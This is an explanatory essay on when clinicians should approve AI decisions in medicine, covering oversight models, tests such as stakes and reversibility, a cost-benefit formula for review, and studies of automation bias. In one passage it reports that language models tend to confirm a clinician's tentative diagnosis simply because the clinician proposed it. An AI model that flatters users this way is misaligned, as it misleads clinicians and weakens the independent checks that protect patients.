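# Which Clinical Decisions Should Keep a Human in the Loop

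## The steps of a clinical decision and the forms of human oversight

A clinical decision is a choice about a patient's care, such as whether to order a scan, what diagnosis to make, or which drug to give and at what dose. Clinicians (doctors, nurses, pharmacists and other licensed professionals) have traditionally made these choices themselves. Artificial intelligence (AI) now does part of the work and sometimes acts on the result. In 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, cleared UpDoc, a program that tells adults with type 2 diabetes how much insulin to take. A clinician sets the targets and limits, and the program adjusts its dose instructions within them, as a physician explains in the Hindustan Times article *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors*.

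The usual safeguard is a "human in the loop", meaning that a clinician must approve each decision before it takes effect. According to *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026), the FDA, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend some version of it. Applying it takes some care because treating even one illness involves many decisions, and software may be good at some and poor at others.

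### One patient, seven steps

A hypothetical 58-year-old woman takes tablets for high blood pressure and finds a lump in her breast that proves to be cancer. Her care for each condition follows the same seven steps.

| Step | The breast lump | The blood-pressure tablets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gathering information | Examination, mammogram, needle biopsy | Home cuff readings, blood tests, list of other drugs |
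| Inferring a diagnosis | Cancer, of a certain type and stage | Pressure still too high on the present dose |
| Listing options | Surgery first or drugs first; remove the lump or the breast | Raise the dose, add a drug, leave things alone |
| Choosing | Which of these she will have | Which of these she will have |
| Carrying out | Operation, infusions, radiotherapy | A new prescription |
| Telling the patient | That she has cancer, and what that means for her | That the dose has changed, and why |
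| Following up | Side effects, signs of recurrence | Another set of readings in a few weeks |

In practice, the steps are less orderly than in the table. The National Academies' *Improving Diagnosis in Health Care* (2015) describes diagnosis as a cycle. The Academies advise the US government on science and medicine. In their account, clinicians gather information, interpret it and form a working diagnosis, then repeat these steps until they know enough to act, though they may still be far from certain. Treatment also informs the diagnosis, since a drug's failure to work is evidence about the illness. Before a risky test or treatment, the report's committee wants an extra check that the leading diagnosis explains the signs and fits the patient. For the woman with the lump, that check comes between the biopsy and the operation.

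Telling the patient also happens throughout the process. *Identifying Facilitators and Inhibitors of Shared Understanding*, an ethnography of acute medical settings, rejects the older view that a doctor collects the facts and then delivers the diagnosis at the end. The National Academies count a failure to communicate the diagnosis as a diagnostic error in itself. So a hospital computer that releases a biopsy result to the woman's phone has taken over some of the telling, whether or not anyone planned it.

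The committee adapted its cycle from engineering. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) gave designers a way to decide which functions to automate and how far. It separates acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and implementing it, and gives each function its own scale from fully manual to fully automatic. Under that scheme, a hospital could let software read the woman's mammogram, have a pathologist read the biopsy, use another program to assemble the options, and leave the choice to her and her surgeon. It could also let a program manage her tablets entirely. For this one patient, "Should AI decide?" is at least fourteen questions, and the answers affect each other. Some cancer drugs raise blood pressure, for example, so a program that adjusts her tablets needs information about her chemotherapy.

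Existing systems stop at different steps of a clinical decision. Microsoft built a group of cooperating programs to prepare cases for tumour boards, the meetings at which specialists agree on a cancer patient's plan. *Beyond autonomy* reports that the system combines scans, pathology and clinical records and cuts preparation from hours to minutes, but that clinicians found it could not replace the discussion.

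Even when a clinician makes the final decision, it matters whether the software only supplies information or also recommends what to do. *Avoiding the AI 'Off-Switch'* (Lawton, Porter and Habli, 2025) describes simulated consultations in which experienced clinicians from Britain's National Health Service saw actors playing patients and had a mock AI tool available. The clinicians had to decide whether to move a patient to insulin or whether to advise a caesarean section. One version of the tool supplied only facts, such as the risk that the uterus would rupture, while others also recommended a course of action. Clinicians generally preferred the facts alone. In the caesarean case, one objected to the tool choosing between the options, because its recommendation left out the patient's mental health and the trauma of her last delivery. Preferences in a simulation don't show that patients would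 fare better with facts alone, and the paper's advice against recommendations rests partly on current UK liability law.

### Ways for a clinician to oversee the software

Suppose the woman's home readings run high for a fortnight and a program works out that her dose should go up.

With a human in the loop, the patient stays on her old dose until a clinician approves the new one. With a human on the loop, the program issues the prescription by itself while a clinician watches, perhaps on a screen that covers several hundred patients, and can step in. In retrospective review, a clinician checks changes after they have taken effect. The clinician might read every change at the end of the week, which could still catch a mistake in the patient's case, though she may have been taking the wrong dose for days. Reading only a sample, say one change in twenty, will probably miss her case, but it can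 show whether the program makes too many mistakes in general.

Under escalation alone, a clinician sees her case only if the program hands it over, either because it meets a rule (such as a potassium level outside a set range) or because the program rates its own answer as uncertain. If the program is wrong but confident and no rule applies, no clinician reviews the case. *AI-Instigated Human Oversight* (Singha Roy, 2026) argues that present arrangements rely too heavily on outside triggers for review and proposes that the model itself should request human review. This can only work as well as the model estimates its own uncertainty.

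Programmes can combine these forms of oversight. UpDoc's clinicians set limits beforehand, and within those limits the software may withhold advice or escalate by telling the patient to seek help. Human approval can also be required for one outcome but not another. *A Patient's Journey with Medical AI*, a bioethics teaching tool from the Hastings Center, mentions a California law that lets insurers use AI alone to approve a claim but not to deny one.

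The terms vary between sources. The American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA), a US professional body for health computing, describes humans as in, on or out of the loop in *AI Supports Better Decisions. Humans remain responsible*. "Out of the loop" means that the software decides and acts without human review. *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026) distinguishes five levels by who authorises the action. At the two lowest levels, the software informs or advises and a clinician decides, which is what people usually mean by decision support. At the third, the software prepares an order, and a clinician must knowingly release it for that particular patient. At the top two, the order goes out without this release, within fixed bounds at the fourth level and with room to adapt at the fifth. Software at these top two levels is an autonomous system, meaning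 that its output takes effect without a clinician approving that case.

Liu and Liu assign a level to each combination of task, action and setting of use. A single product could therefore be at the second level for the woman's cancer and at the fourth for her tablets. They also don't treat the higher levels as a goal. They say that advice or human-confirmed action may remain the right arrangement.

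Requiring a person to approve an AI system's output guarantees little by itself. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* says the overseer needs knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it and a practical means of intervening. A person monitoring several hundred patients on a screen may have the authority and means to intervene but lack the time to assess the output. AMIA's *Proposed Policy Positions* adds that people also have to oversee the software away from the bedside, when they design it, approve it for a hospital and monitor it afterwards. Some systems keep learning from new cases, and their performance can drift in ways that no clinician would notice from one patient.

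### Informed consent and shared decision-making

Informed consent is a patient's agreement to a test or treatment after someone has explained what it involves, what could go wrong and what the alternatives are. Shared decision-making goes further, because the clinician and patient choose a plan together based on the medical facts and what matters to the patient. The woman with the lump might accept a larger operation in the hope of avoiding radiotherapy, or accept radiotherapy to keep her breast. Her clinicians can't learn from the biopsy which she would prefer.

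Consent can go wrong even when a clinician is in the loop. The Hastings Center describes a hypothetical patient, Mrs. Jones, who has a dark spot on her neck and encounters AI five times. A chatbot that she mistakes for a human tells her to see a doctor. A recording program writes up the visit and suggests a diagnosis. A handheld device scores the spot, another program proposes either watchful waiting or immediate removal, and an insurer's algorithm refuses follow-up imaging. Her doctor looks at the software's suggestions and leans towards waiting, but never tells her that software contributed to the plan or that another doctor might have treated her more aggressively.

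Views differ on whether the doctor should have told the patient about the software. The Hastings Center holds that disclosure protects her autonomy but admits that it takes up clinicians' time. Lawton and colleagues would leave disclosure to the clinician's discretion, because doctors use many tools without announcing them and a disagreement with the software could worry the patient. In either case, informed consent requires the doctor to tell her about surgery, regardless of who or what first suggested waiting.

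### Three kinds of software and their errors

The oldest clinical programs follow fixed if-then rules written by experts, and hospitals have used them since the 1980s and 1990s, according to Lawton and colleagues. A rule for the woman's tablets might raise the dose by one step if three readings exceed a threshold and her kidney tests are normal. The same input always gives the same answer, and a reviewer can find the rule that produced a bad one. These programs fail on cases their rules don't cover, such as a patient who has just started a cancer drug that affects blood pressure.

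A trained image classifier has no such list of rules. It learns to score new pictures from a large number of labelled ones. Classifiers have matched human experts at detecting skin cancer and diabetic retinopathy, a form of eye damage. They tend to go wrong on pictures unlike the ones they learned from, so it matters whether the device that scored Mrs. Jones's spot had learned from enough skin like hers. A score without an explanation also gives a doctor little basis for judging whether it is right. Toro-Tobon describes an endocrinologist who judges a thyroid nodule to be a harmless cyst while the AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. Accepting the flag could lead to needless and possibly harmful care. If the doctor overrides it, they have to document their reasons and reassure the patient, and they are liable for a delayed cancer diagnosis if the tool was right.

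Large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, learn from enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next. They can take a history, suggest diagnoses, draft a prescription and explain it to the patient, so a single model can be involved in nearly every row of the table. Their mistakes read as fluently as their correct answers, and they may answer the same question differently the next day. They also tend to agree with people. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* warns that a model asked to verify a clinician's tentative diagnosis may confirm it because the clinician proposed it. A hospital should therefore not count such a confirmation as a second independent check.

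Developers now use these models to build agents, which are programs that carry out a series of steps without waiting for a prompt. An early mistake, such as a misread drug list, can then affect the diagnosis, the options and the order before a clinician sees anything.

### The dispute over required approval

Andrew Parsons of the University of Virginia and Adam Rodman of Harvard, both physicians, accept that AI can match or beat doctors at diagnosis from written cases. Their argument, set out in UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026), concerns the next step, choosing a treatment, which means choosing which risks a particular patient should run. Trials and guidelines fit the populations that researchers studied, but many real patients have several illnesses at once or want something other than what the trial measured. Good doctors therefore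 often depart from the textbook answer, and "someone must answer for that deviation". A clinician who must answer for the result and expects to see the patient again weighs the options differently from a system that faces no consequences.

Parsons and Rodman say that a clinician owns a decision only if he or she still reasons about it. Many approval schemes would fail this condition, because a doctor can satisfy them by clicking "approve" forty times in a morning without doing the reasoning that Parsons and Rodman say approval is meant to ensure.

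A more practical argument is that the clinician in the room presumably knows the patient and the hospital and can judge whether the software suits both, as *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* (2026) points out. John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association (AMA), said in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) that "physicians have to be in the loop" and asked who would want a language model to treat their chest pain. The AMA's October 2026 framework for AI agents is more flexible. It holds that clinical authority "should be earned through evidence", with oversight that can change as the evidence does (Kallur, *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*).

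The opposing case appeared in JAMA, a leading medical journal, in August 2026. In *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors argue that AI already rivals or outperforms doctors at eliciting information, diagnosing, choosing tests, prescribing according to guidelines and managing chronic disease. Once AI alone is consistently better than a human alone, they say, adding a human to correct it makes the result worse. They cite a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments with that pattern, and they expect skilled people to override good advice because they distrust algorithms. (Others fear automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough.)

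Requiring approval can also delay treatment. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which patients who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached the right dose in a median of 15 days, against more than 56 days under standard care. Standard care also has errors. By a conservative estimate in the National Academies' report, 5 percent of US adults who seek outpatient care experience a diagnostic error each year.

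The evidence for the JAMA essay is uneven, as the essay partly concedes. Most of it comes from simulated cases. In one study an AI system reached the correct diagnosis about four times as often as physicians did, but the physicians had to work without colleagues, textbooks or the internet. Two of the essay's authors also have a financial interest in the outcome. Neal Khosla runs the health company Curai, and Vinod Khosla has investments in Curai and OpenAI. *AI doesn't know you, but a good physician does* (2026), a physician's article in The Blaze, objects that none of the cited studies is a double-blind, multicentre trial with hard clinical end points. That is a demanding standard, since it would be very hard to blind patients to whether a doctor is present, but the point about end points is fair. Days to the right insulin dose is a useful measure, but it doesn't show whether patients have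 fewer heart attacks or deaths. In a 2026 Kenyan trial mentioned in the Hindustan Times column, AI improved diagnoses without significantly reducing treatment failure.

The two sides are also often discussing different rows of the table. Emanuel and his co-authors' claim about treatment concerns prescriptions that follow guidelines, and they do not claim that machines can perform surgery. Parsons and Rodman are most concerned with patients for whom a doctor should depart from the guideline. The JAMA argument is hard to dismiss for the woman's tablets, where the target is a number and there will be another reading next week. It is much less helpful in deciding whether she should keep her breast. The two sides disagree directly about decisions like her chemotherapy, which has detailed guidelines but which she may have good reasons to refuse.

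## Stakes, reversibility and other tests for sorting decisions

Writers on clinical AI mostly accept that some decisions need a clinician's approval and others don't, but they are less clear about how to tell which. *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance* notes that existing frameworks don't clearly define how oversight should change as software gains autonomy. Zhu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Designing and evaluating large language model-enabled clinical decision support for heart failure*, reject a blanket human-in-the-loop requirement as "too vague" even for a single disease.

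Five considerations recur in the proposals: how much harm a wrong decision would do, whether anyone could undo it, whether anyone would notice it, how much the right answer depends on the patient's values, and how well the system has been tested on patients like the one being treated.

### The five tests

Nearly every scheme starts with stakes, meaning how much harm a wrong decision can do to the patient. *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare* has four tiers based on how severe and direct the harm would be, from administrative errors to actions that could injure someone immediately. *Balancing Innovation and Control* argues that human oversight of every output is neither practical nor necessary and should be proportionate to the potential harm. Participants in *Cautious optimism*, a study of public attitudes to medical AI, also wanted oversight to depend on risk, although one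 of them considered all of healthcare high-risk.

Reversibility is how far someone can undo the harm from an error after noticing it. It doesn't always depend on how serious the harm is. A severe drop in blood sugar is dangerous, but sugar corrects it within minutes if someone is there to give it, while a surgeon who removes slightly too much healthy skin causes a small but permanent harm. Bisson, Voelker and colleagues (2026), in *Six Interventions for the Responsible and Ethical Implementation of Medical AI Agents*, want software to call in a human whenever a decision crosses a preset threshold, and give high-risk interventions and irreversible outcomes as examples. Zavaleta-Monestel, Castro-Gamboa and Mora-Jiménez (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Should Not Prescribe Alone*, propose that review of drug decisions should increase with severity, irreversibility and the difficulty of monitoring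 the patient. They list drugs that AI should not start, stop or substantially change by itself, including anticoagulants, opioids, chemotherapy and insulin. They describe the scheme as their own unvalidated proposal, and UpDoc's insulin program is already hard to reconcile with it.

Detectability is how likely someone is to notice an error while there is still time to correct it. Engineers have scored it for decades in failure mode and effects analysis, a method that lists the ways each step of a process can go wrong. *Towards quality management of artificial intelligence systems for medical applications* (Mercolli, Rominger and Shi, 2024) uses a version from radiotherapy. Staff score each failure from 1 to 10 on how often it occurs, how severe it is and how hard it is to detect, then multiply the three scores. A detection score of 10 means staff would catch the failure at most a fifth of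 the time.

Their example is software that looks for tumours on a scan. A hardware failure scores 1 × 5 × 1 = 5, because it is rare and obvious. An unreliable model that produces wrong output scores 3 × 8 × 10 = 240. The scores are illustrative, but most of the gap comes from detection, since nothing on the screen shows that a tumour was missed. Similarly, Zhu and colleagues think the most important errors in heart failure may be omissions, such as a potassium result that the software missed. A doctor would lower the detection score by reading the scan independently, but probably not by looking only at what the software marked.

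The right answer to some clinical decisions depends on what the patient wants. Bisson and colleagues imagine a 67-year-old with advanced pancreatic cancer who has exhausted two lines of treatment and wants a third, whatever the odds. An AI that recommends palliative care overrides the patient's wishes, and one that gives the drugs may hasten the patient's death. Neither choice is a technical error. Pan, Liu and Liu (2026), in *Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI*, say that authority over preference-dependent decisions ultimately rests with the patient. Software can also settle a question of preference without anyone noticing that it has done so. According to *Ethics of AI in Medicine*, IBM's Watson for Oncology ranked treatments by how much they lengthened life, without accounting for quality of life.

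The last test is whether the software has been shown to work in the setting where it will be used. *From Algorithm to Bedside* (Abdelqader, Alkhateeb and colleagues, 2026) gives clinicians seven questions to ask of any AI tool, including "Were patients like mine studied?" Its cautionary example is the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of US hospitals installed to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When researchers at a large academic centre checked it on their own patients, it missed two-thirds of those with sepsis and still raised alerts in 18 percent of all hospital stays. Zavaleta-Monestel and colleagues treat good results from elsewhere as evidence of technical capability, but ask for a fresh evaluation against each hospital's own patients, drug lists and staffing. Pan and colleagues move a task into a stricter category when the software is used outside the setting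 where it was validated.

### A rule for when approval is worthwhile

These tests can conflict, so it helps to put them on one scale. Medicine has a precedent in the work of Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer, who in 1980 worked out when a doctor who is unsure of a diagnosis should order another diagnostic test and when to treat or not treat without one. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* sets out their reasoning for tuberculosis. An imperfect diagnostic test has four possible results (it finds the disease, misses it, raises a false alarm or correctly gives the all-clear), and the doctor weighs the value of each by its probability. The test is worth doing only when the probability of disease is in a middle range. Below that range the doctor should rule the disease out, and above it start treatment, because the result wouldn't change the decision.

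A clinician's approval works like an imperfect test of the machine's decision. It catches some wrong decisions, misses others and occasionally rejects a right one. Approval before action is worthwhile when

**p × c × L × (1 − d) > k + o × M**

- p is the system's error rate.
- c is the share of its errors that the reviewer catches.
- L is the harm of an error.
- d is the share of that harm that someone could undo later anyway.
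- k is the cost of the review, including any harm from delay.
- o is the rate at which the reviewer overturns correct decisions.
- M is the harm of overturning one.

The left side is the lasting harm that the reviewer prevents in an average case. The right side accounts for the time the review takes and the reviewer's own mistakes. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, derives a similar rule for software that reads invoices and bank statements, in which a case goes to a person only if the expected loss from leaving it to the machine exceeds the cost of review plus the loss from errors that remain afterward. Lonkar also wants firms to record how often reviewers change a correct output, which is the o in the rule above. The paper is theoretical and reports no data, and the clinical version of the rule is no better tested.

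Four of the five tests relate to terms in the formula. The stakes are L. Reversibility and detectability together determine d, because someone has to notice a harm before anyone can undo it. Detectability at the moment of review also affects c. Testing is the way to find p.

Value-dependence doesn't fit the formula, because errors can only be counted against a right answer, and for the patient with pancreatic cancer there isn't one until the patient's wishes are clear. A clinician who approves the plan without asking about those wishes has the same problem as the machine. Value-dependence therefore has to come first, as a separate question, and the formula applies to the decisions that remain once the patient has chosen.

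### Three orders

The numbers below are invented. One unit of harm might be a day of mild side effects. In all three cases, the machine is wrong 1% of the time (p = 0.01) and the reviewer catches half of its errors (c = 0.5). A statin lowers cholesterol. An anticoagulant slows clotting, so too much can cause a serious bleed and too little can lead to a stroke.

| Order | Harm of an error (L) | Share that someone can undo (d) | Gain from review | Cost of review |
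| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Statin refill | 10 | 0.9 | 0.005 | 0.04 |
| Anticoagulant refill | 500 | 0.3 | 1.75 | 0.04 |
| Chemotherapy order | 1,000 | 0.1 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

For the statin, the gain from review is 0.01 × 0.5 × 10 × 0.1 = 0.005, and the burden of review is eight times as large. The gain is more than forty times the burden for the anticoagulant and ten times the burden for chemotherapy. The burden of reviewing each refill is assumed to be a minute or two of a clinician's time and a short wait (k = 0.02), plus a minor nuisance for the one refill in a hundred that the reviewer wrongly blocks (o × M = 0.01 × 2 = 0.02). The chemotherapy review takes longer (k = 0.25), and a wrong rejection does more harm (o × M = 0.01 × 20 = 0.2).

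Both refills are routine. They may look identical on the screen, and a clinic might put them in the same queue, yet reviewing one is worth 350 times as much as reviewing the other. "Routine" describes how often a decision comes up and how little thought it usually takes, neither of which is among the five tests. Several published schemes sort decisions mainly by type of task, so they can put such different decisions in the same category. Abdelqader and colleagues put all autonomous prescribing, whether of a statin or an anticoagulant, in a red zone that hospitals should avoid without formal evidence and governance. Zhu and colleagues do better by letting the category change with the patient. They consider booking a follow-up visit ordinarily low-risk, but riskier if the patient has had low blood pressure or worsening kidney tests. Similarly, renewing blood-pressure tablets for the woman with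 the breast lump could stop being a low-stakes decision once she started chemotherapy.

The result also depends heavily on the reviewer. Suppose the person approving chemotherapy orders is working through a long list and catches only one error in twenty, so c falls to 0.05. The gain drops from 4.5 to 0.45, which only equals the review's burden (k). k might also fall a little, because a hurried glance takes less time than a proper check, but the order still waits in the queue. The anticoagulant review would still be worthwhile after the same drop (0.175 against 0.04), mainly because its burden is so small.

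The result is less robust to a change in M, the harm from one wrongly blocked refill. The value in the table is for a blocked refill that leads to a phone call. If the patient instead goes without the drug for some weeks, M might be 200. A reviewer who wrongly blocks one refill in a hundred then causes an average of 2 units of harm per refill, more than the 1.75 that the review prevents. A clinic that wants clinicians to approve anticoagulant refills therefore also needs a way to keep patients supplied while someone sorts out a query.

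### How much testing would justify dropping the review

Approval stops being worthwhile below the error rate at which the two sides of the rule are equal. With the table's numbers, that rate is 8 percent for the statin, 0.1 percent for chemotherapy and about 0.023 percent (one in 4,400) for the anticoagulant.

Showing that a machine is that accurate takes a lot of checking. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a study of the time that AI saves in drafting documents, gives a rule of thumb that claiming nobody needs to review a task requires roughly 3/q audits without an error, where q is the acceptable error rate. The probability that a system with a true error rate of q makes no errors in n independent audits is (1 − q)ⁿ, which falls to about 5 percent when n reaches 3/q. After that many error-free audits, one can be about 95 percent confident that the true rate is below q.

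The statin program would need about 38 clean audits, the chemotherapy program 3,000 and the anticoagulant program 13,000. The anticoagulant program needs the most because its review is so small a burden that only an extremely accurate machine would make it a waste. These are minimum figures, since they assume that the audits are independent, that the auditor would recognise an error, and that the audited patients resemble the ones the machine will treat. In the drafting study, 140 clean documents put the error rate below 2.1 percent, but they came from only 20 packets of material, and the paper concedes that counting them as independent was generous. Three thousand chemotherapy orders from one cancer centre might not be independent either.

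### If the machine is more accurate than the doctor

If a machine makes fewer mistakes than a doctor, patients have the most to gain from it where mistakes do the most harm, but tests based on stakes tend to reserve those decisions for people. The JAMA essay by Emanuel and his colleagues is open to this objection, which is worth checking with some arithmetic.

Suppose that doctors writing chemotherapy orders without help get 3 percent wrong and the machine gets 1 percent wrong. With the table's other numbers, the doctors' errors do 27 units of lasting harm per order and the machine's do 9, so keeping the machine out would add 18 units of harm per order. That is a reason to use the machine, but it doesn't settle whether someone should check its orders. Adding the reviewer from the table reduces the harm from 9 units to 4.5, plus 0.45 for the review. The best arrangement in this example is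 for the machine to write the order and a clinician to approve it.

The objection is harder to answer if the reviewer tends to overturn good decisions, because higher stakes raise M as well as L. In the extreme case, review takes almost no resources and wrongly overturning an order does as much lasting harm as the machine's error. The stakes then cancel out of the formula, and review helps only if p × c is greater than o, meaning that the reviewer corrects more errors than they introduce. With the table's figures, the reviewer must wrongly overturn fewer than one order in 200. If the machine's error rate falls tenfold and the reviewer doesn't improve, the limit becomes one in 2,000. High stakes are therefore a poor argument for requiring approval when nobody has measured how often the reviewer corrects errors and how often they introduce them.

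A hospital can reduce the damage by limiting what a single reviewer may do. Pan and colleagues would send serious cases, including conflicts between the AI's output and the physician's judgment, to a second review. That should make o smaller but k larger.

### The same error in many patients

A single statin refill looks negligible, but a program might handle ten million of them. *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (2026) quotes an interviewee who made this argument about medical histories that AI writes directly into patients' records. With enough patients, the interviewee expected "terrible mistakes" that would severely affect lives. Zavaleta-Monestel and colleagues raise a similar concern about MIRA, an experimental agent that prescribed for simulated patients in a mock hospital record system. MIRA made the most errors in the route of administration, and they warn that such apparently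 small weaknesses may become important when repeated at scale.

Repeating a decision many times doesn't by itself change whether a human should review it, because repetition multiplies both the harm that review prevents and the clinician time it takes. With the invented numbers, reviewing ten million statin refills would prevent 50,000 units of harm, but the same clinician time could prevent 400,000 units elsewhere.

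Correlation is the more serious problem. The formula treats errors as random, but a fault in shared software gives the same kind of wrong answer to everyone it affects. This happened in England before the current generation of AI, with an ordinary calculator called QRISK2. It estimates a person's chance of a heart attack or stroke over the next ten years, and general practitioners (GPs) use it in deciding whether to offer a statin. In April 2016 TPP, the company behind a widely used records system, discovered that its built-in version had been misreading codes in patients' notes. Scores going back to 2009 might be wrong, according to an NHS England letter published in Pulse's *In full*. TPP estimated that 260,000 to 270,000 patients were affected, or about 100 in each of 2,600 practices, according to Digital Health's *QRisk2 in TPP “fixed” but up to 270,000 patients affected*.

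The average gap between old and recalculated scores was fairly small. The main risk was to patients whose score had crossed the treatment threshold for statins, which was 20 percent until 2014 and 10 percent afterwards. A GP who saw a score of 9 percent had no particular reason to suspect that the correct score was 11.

GPs were in the loop for all seven years, since the calculator never prescribed anything. Case-by-case approval was a weak defence because each score looked plausible and every practice using the built-in tool had the same fault. In the rule's terms, c was close to zero. Some of the harm may have become permanent before anyone noticed, and correcting the rest required thousands of practices to recall patients at the same time. Doctors who cleared the calculator and typed in the details by hand got a correct score, as did those who used the online version, so running a few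 hundred patients through the built-in and online versions could have exposed the fault years earlier. Retrospective review of a sample works better for this kind of error and takes far less work than approving every case.

A shift across many decisions can also do harm even when no single decision seems wrong. In Harvard Magazine's *AI is Making Medical Decisions—But For Whom?* (2025), Isaac Kohane of Harvard Medical School said that software that lowered insurers' approval rate for care by three percent could redirect billions of dollars. Each refusal might have a respectable rationale, and only someone who compared the totals would see the change.

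### Patients who would otherwise see nobody

Hashem Zikry, an emergency physician, writes in the Los Angeles Times that cost and shortages leave most Americans choosing "between AI and nothing", rather than between AI and a trusted family doctor. He describes patients who run out of an essential drug and can't get a refill, and a urinary infection that reaches the kidneys because nobody treated it promptly. Zikry works for Counsel Health, which provides care with AI, and he argues from experience, without trial results.

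The rule accounts for the access argument through k. The table assumed that a clinician would approve an anticoagulant refill almost at once. If approval takes three weeks and the patient has run out of tablets, k might be 50, and a review that gains 1.75 does far more harm than good. A review requirement that protects patients in a well-staffed clinic can therefore endanger them in a clinic with no doctor.

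*Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* (2026), which concerns diagnostic AI in sub-Saharan Africa, argues that every system should let a patient or clinician have a human professional review the output before anyone acts on it, and that this should apply in poorer health systems too. This conflicts with Zikry's position less than it seems to, because a right to ask for review is a weaker requirement than approval of every case. A clinic could honour that right while letting most refills through without review, but it would still need a clinician whom patients can actually reach.

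The argument is strongest for Zikry's examples of care AI could provide, which include birth control refills and treatment for cold sores and yeast infections. Most of these have modest stakes, and patients would often notice if the treatment wasn't working. The argument weakens as the stakes rise, partly because of the fifth test. Zhu and colleagues caution against assuming that a system validated in academic heart-failure clinics will work for rural patients, frail older people or those with advanced kidney disease. Patients with nobody else to turn to may well be the ones for whom p is least certain. Zikry himself wants independent evidence of safety and effectiveness before any such system is deployed.

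### When waiting does the harm

A rule that calls in a human before any irreversible action can miss cases where doing nothing may also be irreversible. Doctors already allow for this. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* explains that they may treat malaria when it isn't very probable, because it can kill quickly, but want to be nearly certain before giving chemotherapy for a suspicious spot on the lung. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* points out that withholding treatment does more harm when the patient is severely ill.

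One mistaken statin refill does little harm, but a patient who never gets the first prescription may go without the drug for decades. The NHS England letter cites modelling by NICE, which writes England's treatment guidelines, that suggested wider use of statins could prevent 8,000 deaths, 28,000 heart attacks and 16,000 strokes a year. The table therefore needs separate entries for a program that only renews statins and one that decides who should start them.

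One response is to require approval in one direction only. Software could summon an ambulance or bring an appointment forward by itself but would need a clinician's agreement to send someone home, much as California lets insurers' AI approve a claim but not deny one. Pan and colleagues lean toward this approach, placing withholding urgent care alongside chemotherapy dosing among the tasks that nobody should delegate to AI. This doesn't help when both acting and waiting are dangerous. Clot-dissolving drugs for a stroke work best in the first hours and can cause a fatal bleed in the brain, so L and k are both very large. In such cases the hospital has to reduce k by keeping a clinician close enough to check the order within a minute or two.

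## Whether a reviewing clinician catches the machine's errors

The value of approval depends heavily on c, the share of the machine's errors that the reviewer catches. The example of the invented chemotherapy order used an assumed c of one half. Since 2025, several groups of researchers have come close to measuring c, some by deliberately giving doctors wrong advice.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the most direct test, which involved 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course on using AI and judging its output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. These physicians put the right diagnosis first in 76.1 percent of cases, compared with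 90.5 percent for physicians given unaltered recommendations. About 70 percent of the participants consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician.

Those averages include the three cases where nobody had tampered with the advice. If the two groups did equally well on those, the fall on the other three was about twice the average fall, or nearly 30 percentage points. Everyone had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether it helped, but it didn't fully protect the physicians from the altered advice.

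To catch a machine's error, a doctor has to notice that the case needs attention, form an independent view, compare it with the machine's output, override the machine, and be right to do so. The chances multiply, so a doctor who succeeds at each step 90 percent of the time catches only 59 percent of errors.

### Noticing the case and forming a view

If a doctor approves 40 orders a day from a machine that makes one mistake in a thousand, the doctor will see a mistake about once every five working weeks, and it will look like the other orders. Experiments are weak evidence about attention under these conditions because researchers plant errors far more often. Doctors could catch fewer errors in real clinics than in experiments, where seeing several bad suggestions within an hour may make them suspicious. But planted errors may also be more persuasive than ordinary ones, and so harder to catch.

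*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports an online experiment in which trained pathology experts relied more on an AI's suggestions under time pressure. More experienced participants relied on them less. Participants also relied on them more when they felt more confident in their decisions, which is a problem for any scheme that asks reviewers to slow down only when they feel unsure.

Sometimes the reviewer lacks the information needed to form a view. Google's AMIE interviews patients by text. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that takes the patient's history but isn't allowed to give the patient a diagnosis or advice. It writes a note with a proposed diagnosis and plan. A primary care doctor with at least five years' experience then edits the note and either approves a message to the patient or asks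 for a follow-up consultation.

The researchers tried this in 60 simulated scenarios with actors as patients. The final decisions were better when AMIE had done the interview than when nurse practitioners, physician assistants or early-career doctors had, under the same restrictions. Reviewing also took less time than full consultations had in earlier work. But the human interviewers were working in an unusual way, and the researchers acknowledge that the study probably underestimates them. A better final decision can also come from a better first draft, so the result is weaker evidence about the reviewing itself.

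AMIE's reviewers could check the note against the whole transcript for omissions. One note reproduced in the paper didn't mention that the patient might need hospital care. But the transcript doesn't contain answers to questions AMIE never asked, and the doctor reading it hasn't seen the patient. Adam Rodman, who works on both AMIE and the o1 study discussed below, told Narang that he looks at patients, examines them and hears the hesitation in their voices (*Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?*, 2026). A doctor who approves orders from the record alone loses most of that advantage over the machine.

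Reviewers may do much better when they can inspect the original evidence. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a crossover trial in which pathologists assessed lung tissue with and without an AI model. They harmfully adopted a wrong AI output in 12 of 5,264 observations, or 0.2 percent. That rate is low largely because the model was wrong only 120 times, and the pathologists harmfully adopted one in ten of those errors. This is still far better than the Pakistani result suggests, although the tasks differ too much for a direct comparison.

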